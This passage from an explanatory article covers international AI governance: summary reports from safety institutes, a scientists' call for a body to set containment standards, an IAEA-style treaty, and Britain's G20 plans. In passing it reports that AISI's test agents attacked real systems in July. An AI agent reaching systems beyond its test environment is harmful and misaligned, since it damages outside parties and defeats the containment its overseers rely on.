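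They therefore work from what others publish and depend on the institutes. If AISI keeps a result private, Bengio's team can't assess it. The institutes could reduce this problem by regularly giving both bodies summaries of their unpublished findings, without model names or dangerous details. The institutes' governments would have to consent, and probably the developers too.

Annual reports are also slow for this subject. At the rate AISI estimated in February 2026, the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete grows nearly sixfold in a year. The shorter updates that Bengio's team has published between editions help. These bodies are best at telling governments such as Kenya's or Brazil's what scientists agree on, without requiring them to trust an institute that answers to the US or UK government, and speed matters less for that work.

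After the September summit, China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called the talks with Washington an "important pathway" but said that the UN should have a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Safak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. American opposition hasn't prevented the UN panel from being set up, but it would matter much more if the panel asked to see an American model.

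### An authority with powers of its own

On 13 October 2026 about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of modern AI, called for a new international body. It would set standards for containment, the measures that stop a model from reaching systems outside its test environment. It would also keep a register of serious security incidents and eventually publish it. *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), an article by the Azerbaijani agency Report relaying Reuters, adds that the signatories want developers to keep frontier models off all external networks at first, under independent oversight.

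Governments would have to create the body, but the signatories ask everyone who develops or tests models with advanced hacking skills to adopt strict containment immediately. That includes AISI, whose test agents attacked real systems in July. An international body could ask whether AISI's new controls are good enough, which is now mostly up to AISI and the Prime Minister's office.

Strict isolation would make tests less realistic, so it matters that the proposal calls for it only "initially". Testers could begin with an isolated model and connect it to a few approved systems once they understand how it behaves.

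Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, gave a different reason for doubt a few days before the letter appeared, telling Reuters that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. But the Act mostly applies to models on the European market, and some of the incidents behind the letter happened during tests.

More ambitious proposals take the International Atomic Energy Agency as their model. In 2023 OpenAI's leaders, including Sam Altman, suggested that the world would eventually need a similar authority that could inspect the most advanced AI projects, require audits and restrict how companies deploy their models. A treaty could address all four dependences, which no other proposal does, by giving such an agency its own budget, a mandate that no single minister could rewrite, a right of access and members from every region.

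A treaty would also need more consent than the other proposals. It would have to include the United States and China to be worth much, and US ratification would require a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

AI is technically harder to inspect than nuclear material. An inspector can weigh uranium and notice if some is missing, but somebody can copy a finished model onto a few drives and leave the original where it was. Supporters of inspection answer that training a frontier model still takes many thousands of specialised chips in large data centres, which are hard to hide. Inspectors could count the chips and check what they are being used for.

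This approach would work well for the next frontier model but poorly for the last one, because developers learn to reach the same ability with fewer chips and open-weight models spread without passing any inspector. An agency could still slow the arrival of the most dangerous systems, but it would need to be ready when they arrive. The IAEA's statute entered into force about three and a half years after President Eisenhower proposed the agency in December 1953, even with US support.

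### Britain's plan for the G20

The British government hopes for an earlier result from the G20, whose members are 19 countries, the EU and the African Union. Andy Burnham told the UN General Assembly in September that he would put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. He offered Britain as an "honest broker" for a single set of global principles, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026) quotes him as saying the principles should secure transparency and access.

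Burnham's tone had become more urgent by 30 November, when he told a parliamentary committee that he wanted leaders to sign a "Manchester compact" at their summit a year later. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that he cited advice from AISI, which believes, but is not certain, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. Days earlier, a cyberattack had disabled services at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, and Burnham said the attackers had used AI tools.

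Burnham proposed four principles: that humans keep control of AI systems, that developers disclose risks and report incidents, that independent experts check how companies manage those risks, and that the public share in the benefits. EconoTimes lists protection against misuse as the fourth principle, instead of shared benefits. The discrepancy may be due to haste, as Burnham's team was still working on the principles over the weekend before the hearing, according to Politico reporting cited by the Greek news site Enikos in *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026).

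The third principle matters most for the institutes. If G20 governments accepted that someone independent should check each developer, they would have to decide who, and whether foreign institutes qualify. AISI has offered its own expertise. Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026) notes that Andrew Bailey, the Governor of the Bank of England, has also called for more international cooperation in testing new models, which gives the idea some support from financial regulators.

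The G20 is a sensible place to try this. Its members include the EU and seven of the Network's nine member countries, along with China, India, Brazil, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. Kenya is represented through the African Union. But the G20 works by consensus, so any large member can weaken the text or refuse to sign it. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) concludes that Britain can lead but needs the support of both the United States and China.

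Trump has given Burnham little encouragement. In September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. In Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA, within days of announcing guardrails with Xi. He seems to object to rules that many countries write together, but to be willing to make a deal with the one rival that could match American models. If so, the two presidents may settle the main terms between themselves and leave Britain to get other countries to sign.

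Britain's claim to be an honest broker is also open to question. It shares intelligence with the United States, and AISI's early access to models depends on American goodwill, so British officials have a strong reason not to annoy Washington. Beijing also has reason to doubt Britain's neutrality. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said in November that China was probably the country best equipped to carry out AI-powered attacks on British infrastructure. That may well be correct, but neutral mediators don't usually say such things about one of the parties.

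Britain's best qualification is AISI, which has published unflattering results about both American and Chinese models. Its proposed technical standards, due before the G20 summit in Miami in December 2026, could be more useful than Burnham's principles. People familiar with the British discussions told Politico that the government would first seek agreement on such standards, which AI companies could largely enforce themselves. They said a formal agreement on regulation would come later, and that they expected the United States, China or both to resist it.

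If the resistance succeeds, Britain could fall back on a smaller coalition. In April Liz Kendall, then Technology Secretary, said Britain would work with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*. A Politico source called the current approach almost a "coalition of the willing". A smaller coalition couldn't compel Washington to release a model for testing. But if the EU, Britain, Canada, Japan and India all required independent tests before a model went on sale, few developers would want to lose those customers, and the requirement could spread as the Basel banking rules did.

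Burnham's summit takes place in November 2027, which he told the committee would be too late to agree safeguards. The Miami summit isn't expected to hold a separate session on AI. Jonathan Black, who used to negotiate for British prime ministers at the G20, told Politico that officials usually settle the framework of a deal in their first meetings, which run until about March. Governments can adopt AISI's standards as soon as AISI publishes them, whether or not Trump and Xi ever sign a compact.
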